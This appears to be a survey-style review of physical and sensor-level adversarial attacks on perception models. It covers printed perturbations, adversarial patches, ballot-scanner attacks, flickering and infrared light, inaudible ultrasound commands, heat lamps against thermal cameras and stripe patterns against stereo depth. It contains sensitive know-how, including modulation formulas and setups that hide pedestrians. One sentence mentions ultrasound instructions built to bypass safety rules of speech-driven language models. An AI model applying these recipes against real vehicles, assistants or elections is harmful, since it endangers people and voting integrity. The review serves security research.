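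Averaging is less reliable against the trigger attack by Nguyen and Nguyen, which used an epsilon of 16/255. CoTTA cut the attack's success rate to about 13%, but the rate rose again to about 41% when the attacker blurred, cropped and flipped the altered images.

### Fixed statistics, medians and larger batches

Keeping the training statistics fixed closes the route through batch normalisation, but it also gives up the accuracy gained by adapting. Wu and colleagues tried a compromise that mixes the two means, and did the same for the variances:

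μ = τ × μ(training) + (1 − τ) × μ(batch)

The weight τ (tau) sets how much the model relies on its training data. In the four-image example, suppose the training statistics match the clean batch. With τ = 0.6, the mean after the attack is 5.2 instead of 7, and the user's image is still narrowly classified as a dog, with a normalised value of 0.22. On ImageNet-C, combining this setting with an adversarially trained model reduced the attack's success rate to about 20% when the attacker had 20 images in the batch. Accuracy on damaged images began to fall only above τ = 0.6. Wu and colleagues warn that an attacker with more images may still succeed.

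*MedBN* (2024) proposes a defence that replaces the mean with the median, which a single extreme value hardly moves. In the example, the median rises only from 4 to 5, so the user's value of 6 stays above it. Nguyen and Nguyen designed their altered images for ordinary batch normalisation, but the images also shifted the median, and the attack still succeeded about 80% of the time against this defence.

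Larger batches dilute the effect of a single image. If the example batch had 200 images with the same mix of values, the attacker's change would move the mean by only 0.06, and the user's normalised value would fall from 1.41 to 1.18. But Wu and colleagues already used batches of 200 images, and altering five was usually enough on ImageNet-C. An attacker who can upload more images can also keep the same share of a larger batch, and ordinary users may have to wait longer for the batch to fill. Adapting to each image separately avoids the problem, but Wu and colleagues note that such methods are usually less accurate.

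## What printing, distance and cameras do to a perturbation

An uploaded picture reaches a model with most of its pixel values intact, but a printed one first passes through a printer, a lens and a sensor, each of which can change the values by more than the 8 or 16 steps usually allowed in digital attacks.

### From a pixel file to a captured image

An attacker might add a perturbation of 8/255 to a photograph, print it and show it to a camera. The printer can't produce every colour that a file can specify. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) explains that laser printers also have fewer than 256 shades of grey and imitate the missing ones with patterns of tiny dots (dithering). A change of a few shades may print as slightly different dots or disappear.

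Colour errors can be much larger than the perturbation. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) allowed for shifts of up to 0.15 in each colour channel, on a scale from 0 to 1, in objects prepared for a colour 3D printer. That is about 38 of the 255 steps. A uniform shift across the picture does little harm to a pattern because it preserves the differences between neighbouring pixels, but errors that vary from pixel to pixel do more damage.

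Lighting can shrink or erase a perturbation. If dim light halves every pixel value, a difference of 8 steps shrinks to 4. Glare can turn part of the picture pure white, which removes any differences there. Poor focus and movement mix neighbouring points, so a pattern that alternates between lighter and darker pixels averages out to grey.

The sensor then samples the scene on its own grid, which rarely lines up with the pixels of the original file. Each point on a typical colour sensor records only red, green or blue, and software estimates the other two colours from the points around it. The camera then usually removes noise and compresses the image.

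### How many pixels a mark covers

Distance limits how much detail can reach the model. For a simple camera facing a flat object:

width in pixels = focal length in pixels × real width ÷ distance

The table assumes a focal length of 1,000 pixels.

| Distance | Mark 5 cm wide | Sign 75 cm wide |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 10 pixels | 150 pixels |
| 10 m | 5 pixels | 75 pixels |
| 30 m | 1.7 pixels | 25 pixels |

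Turning the surface away from the camera further narrows the mark in the image. At an angle of 60 degrees, its width halves, so the 5 cm mark covers 2.5 pixels at 10 metres.

If an attacker designs a perturbation at 224 by 224 pixels and prints it across the whole sign, each printed pixel is about 3.3 mm wide. By the same formula, one camera pixel at a distance of 10 metres covers a square of about 3 by 3 printed pixels and averages them. If those nine pixels each moved up or down by 8 steps independently, averaging would leave a typical change of about 2.7 steps. At 30 metres, each camera pixel averages about 80 printed ones and the change falls to about 0.9 of a step, which rounding can remove.

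A sign also changes size in the image as a car approaches it. At 15 metres a second, the car goes from 30 metres away to 10 in 1.3 seconds, and the sign's width in the image triples. A pattern that works at one size may not work at another. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) reports that changing the distance severely disrupted most attacks in its experiments.

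### Printing a perturbation with a small epsilon

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Alexey Kurakin and colleagues ran the first print-and-photograph test. They printed clean and perturbed images on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone, in normal indoor light and from roughly straight ahead. They cropped each image out of its photo and classified it again.

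Their main measure was the destruction rate. This was the share of images that the model classified correctly again after printing and photography, out of those it had classified correctly when clean and wrongly when perturbed. A destruction rate of 100% would mean that none of the perturbations still caused an error after printing and photography.

Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, repeated the experiment with six ImageNet photographs, an office laser printer and a hand-held phone. The network classified five of the six clean images correctly both from the file and from the photograph of the print, so printing and photographing alone did not reduce its accuracy on these images. The table shows how many of the six it classified correctly under attack.

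| Epsilon | Ordinary PGD, from the file | Ordinary PGD, printed | PGD with print feedback, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 4/255 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 16/255 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The last column comes from an attack that used a real printer and camera at every step of the search. The team printed the current version, photographed it and measured the loss on the photograph. No one can calculate a gradient through a real printer, so the team calculated it for the photograph and applied it to the file as if printing had changed nothing. This works because brightening a spot in the file also brightens it in the photograph. PGD uses only the direction of each change, so errors in its size do not matter.

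A perturbation of 4/255 can survive printing, which weakens any claim that cameras and printers protect a model by themselves. But the attacker in this test knew the model completely and could practise with the same printer and camera. Markers on each page let software straighten the image, and the distance and angle varied little. The sample was also very small, at six photographs.

### Expectation over transformation

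An attacker usually can't practise with the victim's camera or control where it will be. The standard remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye and colleagues introduced. Instead of looking for a pattern that fools the model in one picture, EOT looks for one that fools it on average over many random views. Later attacks often add two terms to make the pattern easier to print:

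minimise over p: average over t of [ L(f(t(p)), y*) ] + a × NPS(p) + b × TV(p)

Here p is the printed pattern and y* is the label the attacker wants. Each t is a random transformation that might rotate p, shrink it, change its brightness, add noise and place it in a scene. At every step, the attacker draws a new batch of transformations, averages the gradients and adjusts the pattern.

NPS, the non-printability score, is a penalty for colours that the printer can't reproduce well. TV, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

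TV(p) = Σ √[(pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²]

A plain patch of colour scores 0, and a checkerboard with squares one pixel wide scores very high. Penalising TV pushes the search towards larger blotches, which blur and shrinking are less likely to erase. The weights a and b set how much these two penalties count.

Athalye and colleagues used a different penalty, which limited the average colour difference between the altered and original objects as the camera would see them. They first tested flat images in simulation, with rotations of up to 22.5 degrees, changes in size and brightness, and added noise. Across 1,000 images, the network gave the attacker's chosen label in 96.4% of random views.

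They then used a colour 3D printer to make a turtle that the network was meant to classify as a rifle and a baseball that it was meant to classify as an espresso. They photographed each from 100 viewpoints:

| Object | Attacker's label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* calls this perhaps the first demonstration that a printed texture on a complex shape could mislead a model from many angles.

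Athalye and colleagues found that a perturbation generally has to be larger to cover a wider range of transformations, since a single pattern has to work under all of them. The method does not guarantee that the pattern will work under transformations outside the chosen range.

### A small area with large changes

Most physical attacks now use a patch, a pattern that covers a small part of the scene and can take any colour, instead of trying to keep every pixel change small. A patch can have strong contrasts, which survive printing errors and dim light. It is also easier to put a sticker on a road sign than to repaint the whole sign with faint noise.

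Which of the two kinds of attack counts as larger depends on the norm. A patch might cover 1% of a 224 by 224 colour image and change each value there by half the full range. Its L-infinity size is 0.5, about 16 times that of a perturbation that changes every value in the image by 8/255. Its L2 size is also larger, about 19 compared with 12.2, but its L1 size, the total change, is only about a sixth as large. An L-infinity limit of 8/255 rules out this patch even though it leaves 99% of the image untouched.

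The best-known early example is Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), which Kevin Eykholt, Ivan Evtimov and colleagues describe in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017). They calculated the perturbation from photographs taken by hand and applied it to a real stop sign as black and white stickers. A research classifier gave the attacker's chosen label in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle. They did not test the sign reader of a production car.

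Patches can also be shown on a screen. In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) displayed them on a smartphone that volunteers held near their mouths in front of a commercial face-recognition camera. The team had no access to the camera's model, so they built the patches using three public models. Five people each tried five patches five times. The camera failed to give the right identity in 48% of trials, or 56% when the search included a total-variation (TV) term, which favours smooth patches. Older patches shown on the same screen caused failures in 24% to 28% of trials. The team had expected smoothness to matter less on a screen than on paper, but the smoother patches still did slightly better on this camera.

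An attack that often succeeds on an image file may succeed less often in a photograph. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) describes a black-box attack that covers about 1% or 2% of an image with thin coloured rectangles. The attack adds rectangles one at a time, keeps the ones that most reduce the model's confidence in the right answer, and later tries replacements. The attacker needs the model's confidence scores but not its parameters.

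In a small physical test, Gupta and colleagues photographed the results with a phone from 20 cm away without any tilt, which is close to ideal for an attacker. STROKE's success rate fell from 99% on the files to 46% in the photographs. IMPACT, an older method that uses irregular patches, did worse than STROKE on the files (85%) but better in the photographs (52%). STROKE's rectangles are often only one or two pixels wide, which probably makes them easy to blur. Gupta and colleagues do not report how often the phone's model misclassified photographs of clean images, so the attack may not have caused all of the errors.

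### Testing one patch across a whole scene

Once a patch is on a wall or a sign, the attacker can't adjust it for each passing camera. A single success rate is therefore of little use unless the researchers also report the distances and angles at which they measured it. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, set out to map where a fixed patch works and fails.

Some researchers photograph a real place from many positions and use Gaussian splatting to build a 3D model of it from small coloured blobs. Software then attaches an adversarial patch to an object in the model and produces pictures from new positions. This is quicker than taking thousands of photographs, and the pictures show a particular real place, unlike those from an ordinary simulator.

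To check AdvScene, the researchers printed patches and attached them to seven objects, including three road signs, a laptop and a book. They took about 300 photographs of each scene and compared the results with two predictions for the same camera positions, one from AdvScene and one from a simpler, more common test that warps a flat picture of the patch and pastes it onto the image. All the figures are success rates for a targeted white-box attack.

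| Distance | Viewing angle | Real photographs | Flat overlay | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 63% | 50% | 59% |
| | 15° to 45° | 30% | 58% | 32% |
| | Over 45° | 0.2% | 60% | 0% |
| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 61% | 44% | 64% |
| | 15° to 45° | 49% | 47% | 53% |
| | Over 45° | 67% | 56% | 62% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 25% | 14% | 42% |
| | 15° to 45° | 20% | 8% | 35% |
| All | | 45% | 52% | 46% |

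The overall averages are close, but the predictions were far off under some conditions. At close range and steep angles, the flat overlay predicted that the attack would succeed 60% of the time, but the real patch almost never worked. AdvScene got that case right but overestimated the attack's success beyond 3 metres, predicting 42% instead of 25%. That matters for road signs, which cars usually read from much farther away. The pattern is also uneven, since steep angles did not reduce the attack's success between 1 and 3 metres. With only seven objects, differences between them may explain some of this.

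Yuan and Zhang then used reconstructed scenes to test which parts of the EOT recipe help. Without random transformations, a patch almost never worked from any view except the one used to design it. Rotation, scaling and perspective changes accounted for most of the improvement, while blur, noise and compression alone gave almost none. The NPS and TV terms made little difference. A penalty on the patch's L2 size also made little difference, which suggests that many patches are more garish than they need to be.

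How much smoothness helps an attack seems to depend on the model. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, removed the smoothness (TV) term from their attack and tested it on three detectors. The attack became weaker on one detector, where accuracy under attack rose from 29.3% to 37.8%, but accuracy barely changed on the other two. These tests were digital. The paper shows pictures of its physical tests but gives no success rates for them.

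### Faint marks on printed ballots

A ballot scanner keeps the distance, angle and lighting nearly constant, so it is a good place to study the effects of printing and scanning alone. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) printed and scanned 144,000 altered images of the small ovals, or bubbles, that American voters fill in.

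The imagined attacker has broken into a ballot-printing company and adds faint noise to the empty bubble beside one candidate's name. The bubble still looks empty to a voter, but the software classifies it as filled. The attacker also knows the model completely. The team justifies this assumption by citing federal guidelines that require manufacturers to disclose their specifications, although a disclosed specification need not include every parameter.

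They trained four models on greyscale images of bubbles, each 40 by 50 pixels. The simplest was a support vector machine (SVM), a linear model with 2,001 parameters. The others were the image networks ResNet-20 and VGG-16 and the transformer CaiT, which has 57 million parameters. They tested each model against six attacks at six strengths, using 1,000 images for every combination. Three attacks limited the L-infinity, L1 or L2 size of the perturbation, and the other three limited the number of altered pixels.

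The team mixed filled and empty bubbles on each page, printed the pages on an office laser printer and scanned them. Software aligned each page and cut out the bubbles. A separate network, the denoiser, then removed some of the marks left by printing and scanning. The table gives robust accuracy before and after this process, at the perturbation strengths the team treated as imperceptible.

| Model | L-infinity 16/255, digital → printed | L1 of 20, digital → printed | L2 of 2, digital → printed |
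|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0.500 → 0.583 | 0.500 → 0.603 | 0.500 → 0.552 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.000 → 1.000 | 0.000 → 0.971 | 0.000 → 0.989 |
| VGG-16 | 0.000 → 1.000 | 0.500 → 0.708 | 0.000 → 0.946 |
| CaiT | 0.500 → 0.540 | 0.499 → 0.501 | 0.498 → 0.503 |

At 16/255, the L-infinity attack fooled ResNet-20 and VGG-16 on every digital image but on none of the printed ones. The attack needed 64/255 to bring ResNet-20 down to 0.556 after printing, but the experts who judged visibility set their limits for that model at 16/255 or 32/255.

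CaiT's scores overstate its robustness. The test set contained 500 empty and 500 filled bubbles, so a model that classifies every bubble as filled scores 0.50. Kamal and colleagues report that this pattern was common. A score of 0.50 can therefore mean complete success for an attacker who wants empty bubbles counted as votes.

The attacks that altered only a few pixels mostly failed, both in the files and on paper.

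### Why some marks survived the printer

The team compared the noise in each file with the noise that remained after printing and scanning. For the L-infinity attack, the average error was 0.062 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as large as the perturbation itself (16/255, or 0.063).

Attacks that printed more faithfully were not more effective. By two of the three measures, the printer reproduced a one-pixel attack most faithfully, yet that attack fooled none of the models after printing. The L1 attack was reproduced less faithfully but was the most effective on three of the four models. The one-pixel attack had done almost nothing in the digital test either, which weakens this comparison. A fairer test would compare attacks that had all worked equally well before printing.

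The L1 attack probably benefited from putting its changes into fewer, darker spots, which stand out better against the printer's noise. Its changes to a bubble can total at most 20, whereas a full perturbation of 16/255 totals about 125.

The denoiser makes the results harder to interpret because it may have removed some of the perturbations, besides raising CaiT's accuracy on clean prints from 96.9% to 99.4%. The team designed the attacks against the classifiers alone, so an attacker who also knew the denoiser might do better. The study does not explain why ResNet-20 and VGG-16 scored slightly lower on clean prints, at about 97%, than on prints altered by the L-infinity attack. The two figures may come from different sets of bubbles.

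### Who decided that the marks were invisible

Six US election security experts looked at printed examples for every model and attack and chose the perturbation strength they considered undetectable. The study used the most common answer across all four models. This was a better check than assuming a standard epsilon is invisible, but it didn't test whether the experts could tell perturbed bubbles from clean ones.

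Using one limit for all four models also hid a disagreement about CaiT, the model with the worst printed results:

| Attack on CaiT | Limit the study used | Limits the six experts chose | Printed accuracy at the study's limit | Printed accuracy at the lowest expert limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 16/255 | 4/255 or 8/255 | 0.540 | 0.999 |
| L1 | 20 | 2 or 4 | 0.501 | 1.000 |
| L2 | 2 | 1 to 4 | 0.503 | 0.813 |

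All six experts set the L1 limit for CaiT at 4 or lower, but the headline result uses a limit of 20. At 4, the limit five of them chose, CaiT's accuracy was 0.746. If all the errors were on empty bubbles, the model misclassified about half of the empty bubbles. At a limit of 2, the attack had no effect.

The L2 result is the most convincing evidence for a hidden attack. Four of the six experts accepted a strength of 2 or more, and at that strength CaiT probably misclassified nearly every empty bubble. Even at 1, the strictest limit any expert chose, CaiT may have misclassified more than a third.

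### How many ballots would matter

The number of ballots the attacker has to alter depends on the margin between the candidates. Suppose 45% of voters choose candidate B, 43% choose candidate A and 12% leave the race blank. The attacker marks A's bubble, which turns a blank ballot into a vote for A. A ballot for B now seems to have two votes, and in the worst case officials discard it, while a ballot for A stays the same. On average, each altered ballot moves the margin by 0.12 + 0.45 = 0.57 of a vote, so closing a gap of 2 points takes about 3.5% of all ballots, or about 1,200 in a race with 34,000 votes. A gap of 1 point would take about half as many.

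This calculation uses the model by Kamal and colleagues without its allowance for chance, and assumes that every altered bubble fools the scanner. Mahmood and colleagues show that a weak attack could also matter if it reached every ballot. If the vote shares were the same but only 10% of the altered bubbles worked, and 30% of the voters whose ballots then showed two votes submitted them anyway, A would gain 1.2 points from blank ballots and B would lose 1.35. A would then win by about half a point, despite the scanner's robust accuracy of 90%, which is excellent by the standards of RobustBench.

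The attack would also be noticeable, because scanners normally return a ballot with two votes in one race, and voters who had to ask for several new ballots would become suspicious. Mahmood and colleagues add that the attack is much better suited to minor races, which many people leave blank, than to a presidential race.

Both teams attacked common research models rather than a voting system in use. Mahmood and colleagues noted in 2025 that no manufacturer had yet been certified under the newest federal guidelines, so details of how such machines classify marks were not available.

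The paper ballots would still show what voters had chosen, and the printed noise would not affect a hand count because a person would see an empty bubble. In a risk-limiting audit, officials check a random sample of ballots by hand and continue until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. Such an audit has a high chance of catching a wrong result, but it would not show that a printer had caused it, and it protects only the races officials choose to audit. A very close result often triggers a full hand recount, so an attacker would need a winning margin large enough to avoid one.

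## Attacks on cameras and microphones that people cannot see or hear

The noise on the ballots had to be faint because voters see the same ink that the scanner reads. An attacker can avoid that constraint by using a signal that the sensor records but people don't perceive. The signal can then be strong enough to change the captured data by far more than any usual epsilon.

| Signal | What people notice | What the sensor records |
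|---|---|---|
| Light that flickers very fast | Steady light | Stripes across the picture |
| Near-infrared light | Nothing | Bright red or purple shapes |
| Heat from a ceramic lamp | No light, and no warmth beyond about a metre | A very hot spot |
| Ultrasound that carries speech | Silence | A voice command |

### Flicker and rolling shutters

Most vehicle cameras expose a picture one row after another, which is called a rolling shutter. If a lamp flashes while the middle rows are collecting light, only those rows get brighter, and a horizontal stripe appears in the picture.

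Suppose the rows start 0.03 milliseconds apart and each collects light for 0.5 milliseconds. A 1-millisecond flash then brightens about 50 rows. If each row instead collects light for 20 milliseconds and the lamp flashes every 2 milliseconds, every row receives about ten flashes and the stripes almost disappear. The attack therefore depends on the camera's exposure time.

The eye blends fast flashes into steady light. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) puts the limit of human perception at 50 to 90 flashes a second. *Invisible Perturbations* (2020) used flicker too fast to see to mislead image classifiers, and Guo's team later adapted the idea to a moving car.

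In one attack, a flickering LED lamp shining on a traffic sign puts stripes in the camera's picture. The stripes drift unless the lamp's pattern repeats exactly once per frame. The sign also moves and grows in the picture as the car approaches, so the attacker's system has to track the car and keep adjusting the flicker. In outdoor tests with a camera used in the reference hardware of Baidu's Apollo driving system, the sign classifier gave a wrong answer in up to 94% of frames.

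An attacker who wants to choose which wrong answer the classifier gives also has to know when each camera frame begins. Guo and colleagues measured this with a device clipped to the camera's power wire, and their attack succeeded up to 97% of the time. Someone would have to attach the device to the victim's car, perhaps during a repair. Even the simpler attack, which doesn't let the attacker choose the wrong answer, requires a copy of the sign classifier that the attacker can run.

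Flashing lights can also cause errors by accident. Feldman, Shams and colleagues found that an emergency vehicle's lights make an object detector's confidence score fluctuate and sometimes fall so low that the detector misses the vehicle.

### Infrared shapes on road signs

People cannot see light with wavelengths above about 760 nanometres, but ordinary camera sensors detect it up to about 1,000. Many cameras have a filter that blocks this near-infrared light. Some driver-assistance cameras have no such filter because they use infrared to improve night vision.

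Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, mounted a small spinning bar of infrared LEDs in front of road signs. The camera blends the positions of the moving LEDs into a bright disc, provided that its exposure lasts for at least one turn:

exposure time ≥ 1 ÷ (turns per second)

In bright daylight a camera may need an exposure of only a thousandth of a second. The bar would then have to turn 1,000 times a second, so the attack is limited to dim light. The table gives the share of video frames that two sign classifiers got wrong in indoor tests with a disc 30 cm wide.

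| Sign | Classifier | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | ResNet-50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop | ConvNeXt | 41% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 km/h | ResNet-50 | 3% | 77% | 100% | 56% |
| 30 km/h | ConvNeXt | 4% | 84% | 100% | 100% |

With the LEDs off and the bar still spinning, both models classified every frame correctly. The 30 km/h sign usually became readable again at 5 metres, which would leave a car little time to react. The most common wrong answer was "no vehicles", which would not give cruise control a new speed. The team tested research classifiers and a camera module without an infrared filter, not a complete car.

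### Commands that only the microphone picks up

A microphone's output is not exactly proportional to the sound that reaches it. If s is the incoming sound, the output also contains a small squared term:

output = a·s + b·s²

The attacker takes a spoken command m and uses it to vary the strength of a tone at a frequency f that is too high for people to hear, such as 25 kHz:

s = (1 + m) · cos(2πft)

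Squaring the cosine gives a constant 1/2 plus a tone at twice the frequency. The squared term therefore contains (b/2)(1 + m)², which expands to b/2 + b·m + (b/2)·m². The b·m term is the original command, now at ordinary speech frequencies. The microphone's filter removes the ultrasound and leaves the command with some distortion.

DolphinAttack used this effect in 2017 to give voice assistants commands that people cannot hear. In 2019, Light Commands replaced the sound with a laser whose brightness varies with the waveform of the spoken command. The microphone responds to the changing light as if it were sound.

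*SUAD* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for a clear line to the phone by sending ultrasound through solid material. The attack activated voice assistants on six smartphones more than 89.8% of the time. *Sirens' Whisper* (2026) uses near-ultrasound to deliver longer instructions that aim to bypass the safety rules of speech-driven language models.

In these attacks, the speech model correctly transcribes a command that nobody in the room heard, much as a vision-language model correctly reads text that appears only after a service shrinks an image. The command can be as loud in the recording as normal speech. An assistant that carries it out may change a stored setting, such as a thermostat's target temperature.

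Liu and colleagues propose that a device emit its own ultrasound to disrupt the hidden command. This blocked more than 98% of attacks and did not affect normal speech. It would not stop a laser attack. Defending against that requires a cover that lets sound through but blocks light.

### Pulsed light against high-dynamic-range cameras

A high-dynamic-range (HDR) camera keeps detail in both the bright and the dark parts of a scene. Many such cameras take several exposures in quick succession, for example of 0.8, 6.25 and 50 milliseconds, and merge them. One standard method divides each pixel value by the exposure time to estimate the brightness of that point, then takes a weighted average:

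brightness = Σ (weight × pixel value ÷ exposure time) ÷ Σ weights

The estimates agree only if the light stays the same during all the exposures. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) varied the light with a flashlight that pulsed 120 times a second. People can't see flicker that fast, but they would still see a bright light pointing at the camera.

Suppose a point has a brightness of 10 and a light pulse raises the estimate from one of three exposures to 40. With equal weights, the merged value is 20. If this happens across the picture, the software may treat the whole scene as twice as bright and darken the final image to compensate. A strong pulse can also overload the long exposure. The software then discards that exposure and relies on the short ones, which contain little detail in a dark scene, so the final image is again darker. These explanations are based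 on standard merging methods because manufacturers do not disclose how commercial cameras combine exposures.

The team tested seven cameras indoors in low light, with a 2-watt flashlight 2 metres away. They compared the pulses with steady light of the same measured strength and with flashing at random frequencies. The table shows how many frames were at least 80% darker with the pulses than with each of the other two kinds of light.

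| Camera | Compared with steady light | Compared with random flashing |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 24.9% |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro (security camera) | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0% | 8.0% |
| Raspberry Pi HQ Camera (HDR not in use) | 1.0% | 6.3% |
| Raspberry Pi AI Camera, Kodak PixPro FZ45, onn Indoor Camera | 0% | 0% |

These comparisons make the loss of visibility look larger than it was. On the Wyze camera, the median brightness value was 11.2 with no added light, 68.2 with steady light and 9.0 with the pulses. The attack made the picture only a little darker than it was with no added light, and most of the difference between steady light and pulses arose because the steady light lit the scene. On the camera without HDR, 27% of frames in one comparison and 30% in the other were also at least 50% darker, so merging cannot explain all of the darkening.

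The eighth device was a comma 3X, which runs the driver-assistance software OpenPilot. In a parked car with the flashlight off, the screen showed a green path on an empty road and a red one when an object was ahead. With the flashlight pulsing 3 metres in front of the camera, the screen showed no path. A traffic cone appeared at least 50% darker in 23% of frames, while a speed limit sign and a pedestrian appeared brighter. The test had no steady-light comparison, so ordinary glare may account for the missing path. Domeke and colleagues did not observe OpenPilot's internal decisions or test a moving car.

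### Did the camera's settings change?

In the HDR experiment, the team saw only the finished pictures and could not read the exposure times or gain, so they could show that the images changed but not whether the exposure settings did. They attribute the brighter pictures from the Kodak and the Raspberry Pi AI Camera to automatic exposure compensation, which is plausible but unconfirmed. Kühr and colleagues likewise inferred from their photographs that the camera's exposure control had reacted to the larger infrared discs.

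The Wyze camera clearly changed one operating mode, switching on its spotlight or infrared lamp in all ten trials with the pulses and in none of the 20 trials with steady light or random flashing. The paper does not report how long the lamp stayed on. The light may have helped the camera, because Domeke's team suggests extra lighting as a possible defence against the pulses.

### Heat lamps and thermal cameras

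Thermal cameras provide stronger evidence of a changed setting. They measure the heat that objects give off, and some self-driving vehicles use them to find pedestrians in darkness or fog. Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues attacked three such cameras with a $20 ceramic lamp made to keep reptiles warm (*The Heat is On*, NDSS security symposium, February 2026). The lamp reaches 240°C but gives off no visible light.

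The lamp can hide a real pedestrian. A thermal camera has to fit thousands of raw heat levels into 256 shades of grey. Under some conditions it does this by simple scaling:

shade = α × 255 × (value − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum)

The researchers estimated α at 0.83 for one camera. With that value, if the raw values in a scene run from 6,500 to 7,500, a pedestrian with a raw value of 7,300 has a shade of about 169. If a lamp raises the maximum to 15,000, the shade falls to about 20, even though the pedestrian's raw value has not changed. The lamp can be anywhere in view because the scaling applies to the whole picture.

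Many thermal cameras use a more flexible method than simple scaling, but fall back to simple scaling when no heat level is common enough to exceed a preset limit. In the pedestrian-crossing tests, the team set that limit on one camera, the FLIR Boson, so that the fallback would happen. With a limit of 2,500, between 19% and 61% of the scenes in three public datasets would trigger the fallback without an attacker. The success rates from these tests therefore apply only to scenes and settings that trigger it.

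The lamp can also create a false pedestrian through the camera's calibration. Thermal sensors drift as they warm up, so the camera stores a correction for each pixel and typically updates it every two to five minutes. If the lamp is in view just before an update, the camera stores too large a correction for those pixels. It keeps subtracting that amount after the lamp is gone, which leaves a dark patch in the shape of the lamp. Foil over the lamp gave the patch a human outline.

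The attack changes the stored correction, an operating setting, until the next calibration. This persistence is unusual because the effects of sensor attacks are generally hard to sustain once the signal stops, as *SenTrojan* (2026) notes. On the InfiRay T2S camera, five seconds of exposure was enough at night, and about 25 seconds after calibration the false person fooled the detectors every time. The Boson needed 60 seconds of exposure for a 90% success rate.

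The team then put the cameras on a car travelling at 40 km/h and ran three object detectors on the images:

| Camera | Real pedestrian missed | False pedestrian detected |
|---|---|---|
| InfiRay T2S | 93% to 100% | At least 91.8% |
| FLIR Boson | 100% | At least 55.1% |
| XK-C130 | 43% to 78% | At least 83.6% |

These are component-level results, because the detectors did not control the car's brakes.

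Reflections inside the lens can also create a false person. They put a faint copy of the lamp on the opposite side of the picture, and the round opening of a thermal camera preserves the lamp's shape. The detectors identified the copy as a person in 61% to 100% of night-time images from a stationary camera 1 to 2 metres from the lamp. When the camera moved at 2.5 km/h, the rates fell to between 24% and 76%.

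Combining thermal and ordinary images helped only partly. When the researchers added calibration patches to a public dataset, two models that used both image types detected false pedestrians in up to 56.4% and 69.7% of images, although the ordinary images showed nothing there. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of thermal attacks, warns that systems often give thermal detections more weight in the dark, so a false heat signal can decide the combined result.

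### Stripes that mislead stereo cameras

An attack can also escape notice in plain sight. A stereo camera has two lenses side by side and judges distance from how far an object shifts between the two pictures:

distance = focal length in pixels × gap between lenses ÷ shift in pixels

In a stereo camera with a focal length of 700 pixels and lenses 12 cm apart, an object 10 metres away shifts by 8.4 pixels between the two pictures. To find that shift, the software has to match each point in one picture with the same point in the other. On a striped surface, it may match the wrong stripes because they look so similar. If the stripes repeat every 4 pixels, the software can measure the shift as 12.4 pixels, which puts the object at 6.8 metres, or as 4.4 pixels, which puts it at 19.1 metres. The same 4-pixel error changes the estimated distance much more when it makes the shift smaller.

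Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, used simple repeating patterns to control the estimated distance of real obstacles. On the commercial ZED2 camera, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. Designing the patterns did not require machine-learning optimisation. The weakness also affected another commercial camera, two conventional matching algorithms, three neural networks, and a model that combines stereo images with lidar.

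In a real driving test, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used autonomous driving framework. Half a second is 15 frames at 30 frames a second, so ignoring single-frame errors would not prevent the attack. The team also demonstrated the attack at up to 40 km/h, but only in the CARLA driving simulator.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a driving test in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The pattern made part of the vehicle appear closer than it was. Even a small pattern can cause this kind of error, and a striped fence can do so by chance. Stripes are inconspicuous in many places, though a projection on a moving car might attract attention.

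Earlier attacks also exploited false matches. *DoubleStar* (2021) used two bright lights that the software treated as one nearby object. Xing, Cao and colleagues report in *DepthVanish* that simply repeating an optimised texture worked poorly on physical patches, so they also optimised the spacing. Plain patterns succeeded in *Illusion of Depth*, so this extra optimisation is not always necessary. Guo and Tan have preliminary results for drones in which flickering light, rather than a pattern on an object, disrupts the matching.

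### Range, equipment and defences

These attacks are not easy to carry out, even with cheap equipment, because the source has to be in the right place at the right time, and some attacks work only in the dark.

| Attack | Distance from camera in tests | Surrounding light | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared disc on a sign | 5 to 20 m | Fails in bright daylight | Access to the sign, and a camera without an infrared filter |
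| Pulsed light on an HDR camera | 2 to 8 m | Much weaker in a dimly lit room than in darkness | A direct view of the lens and fairly accurate aim |
| Heat lamp that hides a pedestrian | Up to 50 m | Works by day and night | A scene or setting that leads to simple scaling |
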